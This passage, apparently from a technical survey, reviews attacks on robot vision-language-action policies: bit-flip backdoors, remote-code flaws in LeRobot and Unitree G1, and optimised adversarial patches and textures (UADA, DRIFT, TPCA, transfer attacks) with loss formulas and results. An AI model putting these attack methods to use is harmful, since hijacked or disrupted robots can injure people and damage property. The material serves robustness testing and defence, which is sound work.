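Random bit flips can do more damage to weights stored in BF16 than in INT8. One in 16 bits of a BF16 weight is the highest exponent bit, so 68 random flips should hit about four of them, and the chance of hitting none is about 1%. Flipping this bit can produce numbers as large as $10^{36}$, which can overflow in later calculations and produce "not a number" values (NaNs). Gao and colleagues found that ten or more random flips in BF16 produced NaNs. In INT8, 300 random flips hit about 38 sign bits, but each change stays within the limit set by the row's scale. Software can detect NaNs and stop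 the robot, but this check would not catch FlipVLA, because the backdoored policy still outputs ordinary numbers.

### Running code on a LeRobot server

An attacker who can run programs on the policy server can replace the weights without flipping bits, or send the robot any command its controller accepts. CVE-2026-25874, the flaw in the LeRobot library, let attackers run programs on the server through the messages it exchanged with the robot. These messages used pickle, a Python format whose data can include instructions that the computer runs when it loads them. According to VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC*, the software loaded such data without requiring a login or encryption.

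The Hacker News reports that a researcher told LeRobot's developers about the flaw in December 2025, and that they replied in January that this experimental code needed an almost complete rewrite. Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck found the flaw independently and published details in April 2026. MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control.

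It is unclear whether the flaw is fixed. VulnCheck's advisory gives version 0.6.0, released on 7 July, as the planned fix. Hugging Face's announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), refers to hundreds of bug fixes but does not mention this flaw. On 16 July, the OSV vulnerability database still listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version, which is consistent with a fix in 0.6.0 but does not confirm one. Owners should check how their installed version reads network messages before they connect it to a shared network.

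Replacing pickle would not be enough to secure this server, because without a login, a stranger could still choose which policy it loads. According to Hugging Face's guide, *Asynchronous Inference*, the server starts without a policy and the connecting client specifies which one to load. The guide's example accepts connections only from the same computer, which is safer, but the guide also describes running the server on a separate machine.

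### Taking over a Unitree G1 by Bluetooth

Attackers can break into some robots without access to the local network. In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take over Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot, one of which uses Bluetooth. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a copy of the Bluetooth vulnerability's record held by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, classes the flaw as missing authentication. Firmware up to 1.5.2 accepted Wi-Fi setup messages from anyone nearby, without pairing or a password, and errors in handling them let the sender run code with full administrator rights. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) adds that this attack could reach the computer controlling the robot's movement. An attacker with this access could interfere with any learned policy on the robot, however well that policy resists altered images.

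Unitree's G1 robot probably has a fix for the attack. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree closed a related hole in its cloud service in July and released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The firmware reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. He also says an infected G1 could infect others in range, though he tested this with only two robots.

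IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes how other researchers had already broken into several Unitree models through the Bluetooth connection used to set up Wi-Fi. The problem extends beyond Unitree. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites a new database in which only 127 of 255 robot flaws have a confirmed fix.

### Which protections to add first

Authentication should come first, because the LeRobot and G1 flaws both allow access without a login, and an intruder with full control of the computer can switch off any weight check running on it. The login must cover every route into the system, including Bluetooth setup and maintenance tools. Connections should also be encrypted so that others on the network cannot read or alter messages.

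Safe file formats are the next defence, because a legitimate client may have been hacked. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading a pickle file can run code, and that PyTorch uses this format for weights by default. The alternative Safetensors format stores weights without executable instructions, and LeRobot already uses it for trained policies. LeRobot's network flaw shows that messages need a safe format too.

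The owner should then require the software to verify a signature before loading a policy. The signature should cover the weights, the settings and the statistics that scale the actions. As with signed demonstrations, this detects only changes made after signing. The owner should add run-time integrity checks next, because they need a trusted original to compare against and protect only the period after loading.

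Network isolation comes last because it leaves the flaws in place and only limits who can reach them. But it is quick to set up, so an owner who has not confirmed the LeRobot fix should start by allowing only the robot to connect to the policy server. A firewall would not have stopped the Bluetooth attack on the G1, so the owner should also turn off wireless setup when nobody is using it.

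## Testing camera images when the attacker knows the policy

An attacker who cannot access the weights or the software may still be able to change what the camera records. The strictest test assumes a white-box attacker, who uses the weights to compute the most damaging image. The result is a worst case only if the search for that image is thorough.

### Gradients for pixels instead of weights

Behavioural cloning adjusts the weights and leaves the recorded images as they are. A gradient attack reverses this. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and the attacker calculates how a loss changes with each pixel and adjusts the pixels. For an image $x$, a change $\delta$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that the attacker wants to increase, the usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

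$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\big[\delta+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}(\theta,x+\delta)\big)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The sign function keeps only the direction in which each pixel value should move, and $\Pi$ brings $\delta$ back within the limits of the threat model.

Those limits usually take one of two forms. In a whole-image attack, every pixel value may change, but only by a small amount such as 1/255, which is one brightness level. The attacker needs access to the camera feed to do this. An adversarial patch may have any colours but must stay inside one region of the image, so an attacker could print it. To make one patch work in many scenes, the attacker averages the loss over many recorded images.

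Like chosen bit flips, tiny pixel changes can have a large effect because many of them push the action in the same direction. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. Suppose raising any one of them from 0 to its maximum would change the arm's forward command by only 0.0001. If every value changes by 1/255 of its range in the most harmful direction, the effects add up to 0.059. With random directions, the typical total is 0.00015, almost 400 times smaller. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows how a policy can tolerate heavy camera noise and still fail after a much smaller optimised change.

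### Why a neighbouring bin is not enough

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, were among the first to attack a VLA policy this way. They attacked OpenVLA and reported that its neighbouring action bins differ by about 0.007, which is about a third of a millimetre if the controller turns an action of 1 into 5 cm.

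An attack on an image classifier typically lowers the probability of the correct class. For OpenVLA, this means maximising the cross-entropy of the correct bin, which an attack can do just by shifting probability to the next bin. Wang and colleagues use this loss as a baseline, called UMA, and propose three others.

UADA aims at action distance. Let $p^i_b$ be the probability of bin $b$ in dimension $i$ when the patch is in the image, and let $y^i_{far}$ be whichever end of the range is further from the demonstrated action. The attacker minimises

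$$\mathcal{L}_{UADA}=\sum_i\big(\tilde y^i-y^i_{far}\big)^2,\qquad \tilde y^i=\sum_{b=1}^{256}p^i_b\,\frac{b}{256}$$

If the demonstrated value is 0.3 on this scale from 0 to 1, the far end is 1 and the loss starts at 0.49. Moving all the probability to the next bin up reduces the loss to only 0.485, whereas moving it all to the top bin reduces the loss to 0.

The loss uses the average $\tilde y^i$ because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the most probable bin the same, so that bin gives no useful gradient. However, the average can change without changing the robot's action. For example, with 71% of the probability on 0.3 and 29% on 1, the average is 0.50 and the loss has halved, but a policy that picks the most probable bin still outputs 0.3. A tester therefore has to run rollouts as well as watch the loss.

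UPA aims at the direction of movement. With $m$ for the demonstrated movement in three-dimensional space and $\tilde m$ for the movement under attack, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{UPA}=\alpha\,\frac{\tilde m\cdot m}{\lVert\tilde m\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}+\frac{\beta}{\lVert\tilde m-m\rVert}$$

The first fraction is 1 if the two movements point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The second term shrinks as the movements grow further apart. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of the two terms.

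TMA aims at a value that the attacker chooses. It minimises the cross-entropy of the chosen bin $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TMA}=-\sum_i\log p^i_t$$

Cross-entropy suits this goal because the attacker now wants one particular bin and not just any wrong one.

To measure how far an attack moves the actions, Wang and colleagues define the normalised action discrepancy. For a set $I$ of dimensions, it is

$$\mathrm{NAD}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{|\tilde a^i-a^i|}{\max\big(|a^i-a^i_{min}|,\,|a^i-a^i_{max}|\big)}$$

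where $a^i$ is the correct action, $\tilde a^i$ the action under attack, and $a^i_{min}$ and $a^i_{max}$ the ends of the range. If the range is −1 to 1, the correct action is 0.2 and the attacked policy outputs −0.4, the action has moved by 0.6 out of a possible 1.2, so the discrepancy is 50%.

### What the patches did to OpenVLA

Wang and colleagues tested four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned for one LIBERO suite, with 500 rollouts per suite. They placed each patch where it covered neither the objects nor the robot. They optimised one set of patches on the version for the Long suite and another on the original OpenVLA with real-world images.

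| Patch | Average failure rate, patch from Long version | Action discrepancy, same patch | Failure rate on Object suite, patch from original OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 23.5% | – | 11.6% |
| random noise | 28.3% | – | 14.8% |
| UMA, one movement axis | 99.8% | 14.1% | 60.8% |
| UADA, one movement axis | 99.8% | 21.0% | 98.8% |
| UPA, three movement axes | 89.7% | 14.5% | 57.0% |
| TMA, one movement axis set to zero | 99.5% | – | 36.6% |

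When UADA targeted all three movement axes, the average failure rate reached 100%. Only the Long results are strictly white-box, because the versions for the other suites have different weights from the one the attacker used.

The results only partly support the argument about neighbouring bins. With patches from the Long version, the cross-entropy baseline caused as many failures as UADA, although it moved the actions less far. UADA caused more failures than the baseline when the patch came from the original OpenVLA (last column). Larger discrepancies did not always mean more failures. On three axes, UPA moved the actions further than UMA (14.5% against 11.4%) but caused fewer failures (89.7% against 99.5%).

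In the TMA experiments, Wang and colleagues tried to force chosen dimensions of the policy's output to zero, but they counted failed tasks rather than how often the output was zero. The results therefore show that the attack makes tasks fail, but not that it controls the robot precisely. Suppressing rotation around one axis caused only 67.6% of rollouts to fail, probably because many of the tasks do not need that rotation.

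### The noise control

Even a patch that hasn't been optimised can disturb a policy. On the Spatial suite, a patch of random noise raised the failure rate from 15.3% with clean images to 28.8%. If an optimised patch raised it to 35%, the increase over clean images would be about 20 percentage points, but only about six of those points would come from the optimisation.

The effect of noise varies between studies, so a tester cannot reuse another paper's control result. In Wang and colleagues' tests, noise added 4.8 points to OpenVLA's average failure rate on LIBERO. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that its EDPA patch raised the failure rate by about 74.7 points over clean images and 53.0 over a noise patch. The noise patch alone therefore added about 22 points.

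The control patch should have the same size and position as the optimised attack patch. A stricter control is the attack patch with its pixels shuffled, which preserves the colours but destroys the pattern.

Wang and colleagues tested a UADA patch on a real Universal Robots arm with a fixed camera. They report that over 43% of attacks succeeded in 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, with a statistical uncertainty of about ten points either way. The result lacks a control because they do not report how often the arm failed with no patch or with a noise patch. They also describe the 43% both as an attack success rate and as a rise in failures. If it counts all failures, and the arm failed 25% of the time without the patch, the patch would account for only 18 points.

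Some of the optimised patches look like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on similar arms from similar camera angles makes the policy especially sensitive to such shapes, but they did not test this.

### Whether other action heads are safer

Early comparisons suggested that flow matching makes a policy more robust. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies under 17 disturbances, including image noise, blur, faulty commands and reworded instructions. π0 outperformed OpenVLA by 27.9 points and π0-FAST by 5.1. π0-FAST uses the same vision-language model as π0 but outputs action tokens, so the 5.1-point gap is the better estimate of the action head's contribution. But most of the disturbances were random, so the comparison reveals little about images optimised by an attacker.

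In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) used gradients to attack five cloning algorithms on simulated tasks. One was Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by removing noise in several steps, much like flow matching. The policies are small image networks that take no instructions. For each policy, they optimised a single change to the whole image, at most 16/256 per pixel value, and added it to every frame. They chose this change to maximise the policy's own training loss, which is the squared error in the action for plain behavioural cloning and the squared error in predicting the added noise for Diffusion Policy.

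The table gives success rates for lifting a cube and for moving a can into a bin. The random-noise figures come from separate, smaller runs.

| Algorithm | Cube: clean / random noise / attacked | Can: clean / random noise / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain behavioural cloning | 97% / 100% / 7% | 76% / 72% / 0% |
| LSTM-GMM (recurrent network) | 95% / 41% / 0% | 90% / 83% / 5% |
| Implicit behavioural cloning | 76% / 76% / 69% | 2% / 2% / 1% |
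| Diffusion Policy | 100% / 100% / 47% | 97% / 99% / 0% |
| VQ-BeT (transformer with action codes) | 100% / 100% / 41% | 97% / 93% / 1% |

Diffusion Policy kept about half its success on the cube but almost none on the can. On a third task, fitting a square nut over a rod, its success fell from 96% to 1%. The cube task accepts imprecise movements, so the result there may reflect the task more than the action head. Implicit behavioural cloning, which searches for the action with the lowest learned "energy", resisted the attack well on the cube, but it almost never moved the can even without an attack, so an attack could hardly lower its success there. The noise column shows that random changes alone accounted for more than half of LSTM-GMM's drop in success on the cube.

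Diffusion Policy's result on the cube had a standard deviation of 34 points across three runs, possibly because the search sometimes failed to find a good perturbation. If so, 47% overstates the policy's robustness.

### DRIFT: attacking the first denoising step

Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that flow-matching policies looked robust because earlier attacks used unsuitable losses. An attacker who uses a loss on the final action has to calculate gradients back through all ten of π0's denoising steps. DRIFT looks only at the first velocity, which π0 predicts from random noise $z$, and maximises how much the patch changes it:

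$$\mathcal{L}_{DRIFT}=\big\lVert v_\theta(z,0,o+\delta,\ell)-v_\theta(z,0,o,\ell)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $o+\delta$ is the same observation with the patch pasted in, and $\ell$ is the instruction. The patch sits over the gripper in the wrist camera's image and covers about 2% of it, though π0.5 required a larger patch of about 8%. Tae and Lee optimised each patch on images from the Spatial suite and used it unchanged on all four suites. Their attack success rate is the share of the policy's normal success rate that the patch removes, so a drop from 95% to 0% counts as 100%.

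| What the patch was optimised to change | Attack success on π0 | Attack success on π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (random patch) | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| image encoder's features (EDPA) | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| final action (adapted from UADA) | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| first velocity (DRIFT) | 99.8% | 99.3% |

All the patches for π0.5 had the larger size. On π0, only EDPA did, because the small version was ineffective.

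Tae and Lee examined five attacked rollouts in detail. π0 closed the gripper within the first seven control steps, instead of at about step 46 as it normally does, and then moved around without coming near the object. On one task, the share of attention from the word "bowl" to the area under the patch rose from 1.7% to around 30%.

The search uses only the first step, but the finished patch is in view during all ten. Patches optimised for any single one of the first six steps worked almost equally well, while those optimised for one of the last four almost always failed. This may be because the network's only inputs at the start are noise and the observation, whereas later the partly formed action already carries much of the information.

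Including more steps in the loss weakened the attack. The attack success rate on π0 was 99.8% with only the first step, 77.5% with the first three and 79.7% with the first five. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients, where a pixel change that disturbs the first velocity may reduce the disturbance at a later step. The gradients for the first and last steps had a cosine similarity of −0.35. Two gradients of length 1 with that similarity have a sum of length 1.14, compared with 2 if they pointed the same way.

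To test this explanation, Tae and Lee used PCGrad, an optimisation method that removes the conflicting parts of gradients before adding them. Attack success rose from 77% to 100% for the first five steps, and from 14.9% to 30.9% for all ten. But cancellation cannot be the whole explanation. For the first three steps, the summed gradient still had 94% of its maximum length, and the attack uses only the gradient's sign at each pixel, so a shorter gradient does not by itself mean a smaller step. The conflict must also change the sign at some pixels.

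On the Spatial suite, the final-action loss had an average attack success of 34.7% against π0.5 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. One run with 100% and two with about 2% would give these figures. An attacker could make several patches in simulation and keep the best, so this loss is more dangerous than its average suggests.

### TPCA: following the whole generation process

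Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, use all the denoising steps. Their attack on π0.5, called TPCA, changes the whole image by a few brightness levels at most. It recalculates the change with 40 gradient steps every time the policy replans, so the attacker needs live access to the camera feed and a fast computer. Leaving out several smaller terms, the attacker maximises

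$$J=\sum_{h=1}^{5}\omega_h\lVert\tilde a_h-a_h\rVert+\frac{w}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\tilde v_k-v_k\rVert$$

The first sum, weighted by $\omega_h$, measures how far the attack moves the five actions that the robot will execute before it replans. The second measures how far it moves the velocities at the $K$ denoising steps (five in this test), and $w$ sets its importance. Setting $w=0$ gives a simpler attack on the final actions alone, which Pan and colleagues run for the same number of gradient steps as a comparison.

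On their main task, both attacks reduced the success rate by 0.98 when pixel values could change by 3/255. At 2/255, TPCA reduced it by 0.91 and the simpler attack by 0.87. The gap was widest at 1/255, where the reductions were 0.38 and 0.17. Random noise had no effect at 3/255.

The advantage at 1/255 comes from one task with eight random seeds. On two other tasks, neither attack reduced success by more than 0.05 at that limit, although TPCA moved the actions further in every comparison.

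TPCA benefits from the same steps that weakened the DRIFT patch. These results may be compatible because the attacks solve different problems. DRIFT needs one patch that works in every scene, while TPCA computes a new change for each image and adds the velocity term to a loss on the final actions. Pan and colleagues did not compare TPCA with an attack on the first step alone, so their results do not show that all the steps are necessary.

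None of the main action heads is safe against an attacker with the weights. OpenVLA's token head and the flow-matching heads of π0 and π0.5 all failed under suitable attacks, and the regression head of OpenVLA-OFT also did badly once the attacker used more than one gradient step. But patches made for π0 rarely worked on π0.5, so it matters whether the attacker has the weights of the policy under attack.

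### When weak gradients look like robustness

An attack may fail because no harmful image exists within the limits or because the search missed one. Gradient masking means that a policy's gradients give an attacker little guidance even though harmful images exist. Picking the most probable action bin has this effect. A flow-matching policy's random starting noise can also mislead the search, because a pixel change that works for one draw may not work for another. If the loss surface is strongly curved, the gradient at the clean image is a useful guide only for small pixel changes.

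The number of gradient steps in an attack can change which of two policies looks more robust, so a buyer who relies on a one-step test may choose the policy that does far worse under a stronger attack. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, attacked two policies with whole-image changes of up to 8/255. OpenVLA-OFT kept a success rate of 83.5% after a one-step attack but only 18.2% after a ten-step attack. DeepThinkVLA, which writes out a plan before it outputs action tokens, kept 55.8% after one step and 49.8% after ten.

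DeepThinkVLA's 49.8% may be too high. Trinh and colleagues attacked it by raising the cross-entropy of its normal action tokens, but a shift to a neighbouring bin changes the action even less than in OpenVLA, because DeepThinkVLA uses 2,048 bins per dimension. A loss based on action distance might do more damage. They also kept the written plan fixed while calculating gradients, although the policy generates a new plan when it receives the altered image.

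Changing the loss can have as much effect as adding steps. *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes an attack designed to make a robot stop acting whatever the instruction. Against π0, standard PGD succeeded 2.5% of the time and random noise never did, while FreezeVLA's objective succeeded 54.2% of the time. Pan and colleagues found that a loss that also penalised the overall size of the change had no effect on π0.5 at 3/255, while their other two losses almost always caused failure. TPCA reduced the robot's success rate by only about 0.07 when it used three gradient steps instead of 40.

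Pan and colleagues also checked that their gradients were not zero. This catches a broken attack program but not a misleading gradient. A tester who finds a policy robust should try harder to break it:

- **More steps and fresh starts.** Continue until extra computing time no longer improves the attack, and report the strongest patch as well as the average.
- **Different losses.** For a token policy, try both bin probabilities and action distance. For a flow-matching policy, try the first velocity, several velocities and the final action.
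- **Larger changes.** When Tae and Lee limited their patch to colours within 5% of its original grey, attack success on π0 was at most 8.2%, but at 10% it was 97%. A test at the lower limit alone would have missed this. If the policy still succeeds when the attacker may replace the whole image, the attack is probably broken, unless the robot can do the task without that camera.
- **A search without gradients.** If trying out changes at random works better than following the gradient, the gradient is misleading. The search needs enough attempts: Trinh and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT kept 95.5% success after a search with 100 queries, but the ten-step gradient attack had already shown that harmful images exist.

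## Testing camera attacks on unseen policies and real robots

If the owner of a policy keeps its fine-tuned weights secret, an attacker can't compute exact gradients for it. The attacker can still compute a patch on another model, called the surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the owner's policy. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) reported that patches worked better the more the attacker knew. Newer studies measure how well attacks still work when the attacker lacks particular kinds of access.

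### From one policy to another

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, made patches on OpenVLA and tested them on OpenVLA-OFT and π0 without using either policy's weights. Each patch covered 5% of the image. Action heads differ between policies, so their method, UPA-RFAS, mainly attacks the features that the image encoder passes on to the language model. It assumes that the victim's features $f_v$ are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's features $f_s$:

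$$f_v(x)=f_s(x)A+e(x)$$

Here $A$ is a fixed matrix and $e$ is what the linear map misses. If adding the patch changes $e$ by at most $\varepsilon$, subtracting the clean image's features from the patched image's gives

$$\lVert\Delta f_v\rVert\ge\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert\Delta f_s\rVert-\varepsilon$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the factor by which $A$ scales the direction it shrinks most. If the patch moves the surrogate's features by 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 3, a factor of 0.5 guarantees that the victim's features move by at least 2. With a factor of 0.1 the bound is −2, which guarantees nothing. Lu and colleagues found that a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's features, and that the best-matched directions agreed almost perfectly. The bound depends on the worst-matched direction, however, so these measurements make transfer plausible but do not prove it.

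| Policy attacked | Success without patch | Patch made on simulated images | Patch made on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The rollouts in the last column, which Lu and colleagues call "physical", also took place in LIBERO. Only the images used to make the patch were real.

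The patches transferred well to OpenVLA-OFT, a close relative of the surrogate, but barely to π0. With simulated images, π0 still succeeded in 88.5% of rollouts under the best older attack and 86% under the new method. Each average covers 400 rollouts, so the difference is only ten rollouts and could be due to chance.

The transfer tests also lack a noise control. Lu and colleagues report results for a random patch only on OpenVLA itself, where it raised the failure rate by 4.8 points, the same as in Wang and colleagues' tests. In *VLAGuard* (2026), a random patch raised OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate from 3.2% to 19.7%. Part of OpenVLA-OFT's drop, and perhaps most of π0's, may therefore come from having any patch in view.

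### Patches that look like a robot arm

Some of the patches that Wang and colleagues optimised against OpenVLA resembled robot joints. Lu and colleagues regard this as overfitting to one robot, which should hinder transfer. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead argue in *VLA-Hijack* that a patch that passes for the robot's arm should work on many policies, because every vision-language-action policy has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement.

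The attack weakens features in the regions the image encoder attends to most, including the arm, and makes the patch's features resemble those of an arm. Patches made on real images and tested in simulation caused an average failure rate of 63.7% across 12 policies, compared with 18–21% for earlier attacks. An ordinary picture of an arm also did better than several of the optimised attacks.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a similar test with a second robot arm added to the scene. OpenVLA then succeeded in only 1–7% of rollouts, depending on the suite, and π0 in 25–61%. These results favour the explanation in *VLA-Hijack*. Testers can also use the added arm as an attack that needs no weights, gradients or queries.

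### From the ancestor model

An attacker may have no related robot policy to work with. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used only the public vision-language model that the target policy was built on. The attack relies on fine-tuning leaving much of that model's visual processing intact.

One part of their attack scrambles the image tokens that enter the language model. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between clean token $i$ and patched token $j$. For an image with $N$ tokens, the attacker minimises

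$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{ii}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the first term separates similar tokens and $\lambda$ weights the second term. The first term falls when a clean token resembles patched tokens elsewhere in the image more than the one in its own position. It stays the same if all similarities fall by 0.3, because the change cancels in the fraction. The second term registers that change.

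The other part converts the image tokens' internal states into word scores, much as TrustVLA does, and lowers the scores for words in the instruction, such as the target object's name. The table shows the combined attack, with patches covering 5% of the image at random positions.

| Policy attacked | Ancestor | No patch | Grey patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | 68.8% | 48.2% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
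| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B | 93.1% | 74.4% | 67.6% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma-3B | 96.6% | 94.4% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

A random patch alone causes more than half of the drop for OpenVLA and UniVLA. Optimising the patch removes a further 16 points from OpenVLA and 22 from UniVLA, but only one from π0.5. A patch made using real images from another dataset gave almost the same result on OpenVLA (32.9%), so the attacker does not need pictures of the victim's tasks.

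The choice of ancestor model matters more. Patches made on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language model but not its image encoder, reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 43.8%. Patches made on PaliGemma left it at 48.7%, making them no more effective than random noise.

Pang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 resisted because its training changed much of PaliGemma and because flow matching smooths out disturbances, but they did not test these explanations separately. Smoothing does not protect against all attacks, since Tae and Lee's white-box patches stopped π0.5 almost completely. An older type of patch made on OpenVLA reduced π0.5's success to 82.9%, lower than any patch made on PaliGemma, its direct ancestor. For some policies, a distantly related robot policy may therefore be a better surrogate than the direct ancestor.

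### Watching only the start of a task

The attacker in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* can access the policy's internals but sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a rollout. The attack places a patch where the policy's attention is highest. It then optimises the patch to move attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to steer the arm into sharp turns.

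With 30 frames, the new attack made OpenVLA fail 81% of LIBERO rollouts on average, compared with 59% for Wang and colleagues' UADA given the same frames. With ten frames, the new attack caused 59% of rollouts to fail. Another policy, Hume, failed about 84% of rollouts with 30 frames, but the attacker made those patches on Hume itself, so this was not a transfer test.

These figures include failures that would have happened without an attack, and the experiment had no noise control. A control is especially important here because a patch placed where attention is highest may cover the object the robot needs. The clean failure rate is also uncertain. With ten frames, UADA's reported attack success rate on the Long suite was only 12%, although OpenVLA fails nearly half of those tasks without an attack in other studies. Either the clean policy was unusually good in this experiment or the patch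 somehow helped it.

Making a patch took about 50 seconds on a fast GPU. At ten actions a second, even a 520-step rollout lasts 52 seconds, so the patch would usually be ready too late to use on the attempt the attacker had watched. The attack is more realistic against a robot that repeats the same task.

The attack also worked on a real arm running OpenVLA. A printed patch, 18 cm on each side and facing the overhead camera, reduced success from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. Both drops are larger than the 43% effect Wang and colleagues reported on their arm, but the experiment did not include a blank sheet of the same size, so it is unclear how much of each drop came from the pattern.

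### A sphere tuned by trial and error

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, did without gradients. They optimised the surface of a sphere with a radius of 3 cm by running π0 and RDT, a diffusion-based policy for two arms, and observing the results. For a texture $P$ and a loss $L$ that falls as the attack improves, each step estimates the gradient as

$$\nabla L\approx\frac{L(P+c\Delta)-L(P-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta^{-1}$$

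where $c$ is a small number and $\Delta$ randomly assigns +1 or −1 to every texture value. $\Delta^{-1}$ inverts each entry separately. The texture has 49,152 values, but each estimate needs only two evaluations. The estimates are noisy, so the method needs many steps. At 500 steps for each combination of 13 tasks and two policies, the search needs about 26,000 evaluations with the sphere. An attacker could do this on a copy in simulation, but hardly on somebody else's robot. *Hidden in Plain Sight* also estimates the attack direction from the policy's actions when the weights are unavailable.

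The reported drops of 31.2–39.9% are percentage points. The following averages come from the individual task results.

| Policy and scene | Without sphere | With sphere | Drop in points | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, clean table | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 | 54% |
| RDT, varied scene | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 | 94% |
| π0, clean table | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 | 52% |
| π0, varied scene | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 | 95% |

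The varied scenes had additional objects and random lighting. The drop in percentage points understates how much more damaging the attack was in these scenes, because the policies succeeded less often there even without it.

Yang and colleagues tuned the sphere on the same two policies they tested, so the results do not show transfer to an unseen policy. They also give no results for a plain sphere. Any unfamiliar ball could disrupt the policy or get in the arm's way, which may explain part of the drop.

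The sphere lowered task success less when fewer cameras could see it. With one camera, success fell by 14–19 points. On a real two-arm robot, success fell by 25.6 points for RDT and 31.8 for π0 over five tasks, which Yang and colleagues describe as retaining about 82% of the simulated effect. But the real robot also succeeded less often without the sphere. As a share of the success rate without the sphere, the drop was 59% for RDT and 53% for π0, slightly more than on the same tasks in simulation (54% and 51%).

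### Textures on the object being handled

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the adversarial pattern on the object the robot is picking up, because the robot has to look at that object but can ignore a ball on the table. LIBERO's physics engine cannot calculate how an object's colours affect the policy's actions, so Tex3D renders the object in a second program that can, inserts it into the simulator's image and uses the gradient to adjust the object's surface. The optimisation gives more weight to moments when the image changes quickly, such as the grasp.

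When the attacker had access to the weights, these textures raised the average failure rate from 24.1% to 88.1% on OpenVLA and from 2.8% to 69.3% on π0.5. With random noise on the same surface, the rates were 31.1% and 7.4%, so most of the increase came from the textures' specific pattern.

The textures also transferred to π0.5, which failed 55% of rollouts on average with those made on π0 and 32% with those made on OpenVLA. Tae and Lee's π0 patches, however, rarely worked on π0.5. A tester who finds that one kind of patch does not transfer therefore cannot assume that other physical attacks will also fail to transfer.

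### What changes in a real scene

According to Liu and colleagues, a physical attack must survive changes in viewing angle, distance and lighting, as well as occlusion, robot motion and automatic camera exposure. Most simulated patches avoid some of these problems because the software pastes them over the finished image, so they stay visible when the arm passes in front of them and do not darken when a shadow crosses the table. The arm can hide a printed patch, and shadows can darken it. Printers also alter colours, and camera blur can remove fine detail.

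Lu and colleagues, whose UPA-RFAS patches weakened when they came from real images, suggest that motion smoothing and mechanical redundancy on a real robot can partly compensate for wrong actions. Their real-robot test used three tasks with three repetitions, and the robot failed every time. Without matching counts for clean scenes and noise patches, we can't tell how many of these failures the patch caused.

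Attackers can prepare for some of these changes by averaging over random transformations. They choose the pattern $\delta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(g(x,\delta)),a\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is an image, $g$ adds the pattern under a random viewpoint, size and brightness, $\pi$ is the policy, $a$ is its normal action and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two actions differ. Suppose one pattern moves the action by 10 cm when the camera faces it and has no effect from the side, while another moves it by 6 cm from either angle. An attacker who considers only the front view picks the first pattern. Averaged over both views, it moves the action by just 5 cm, so the second is better.

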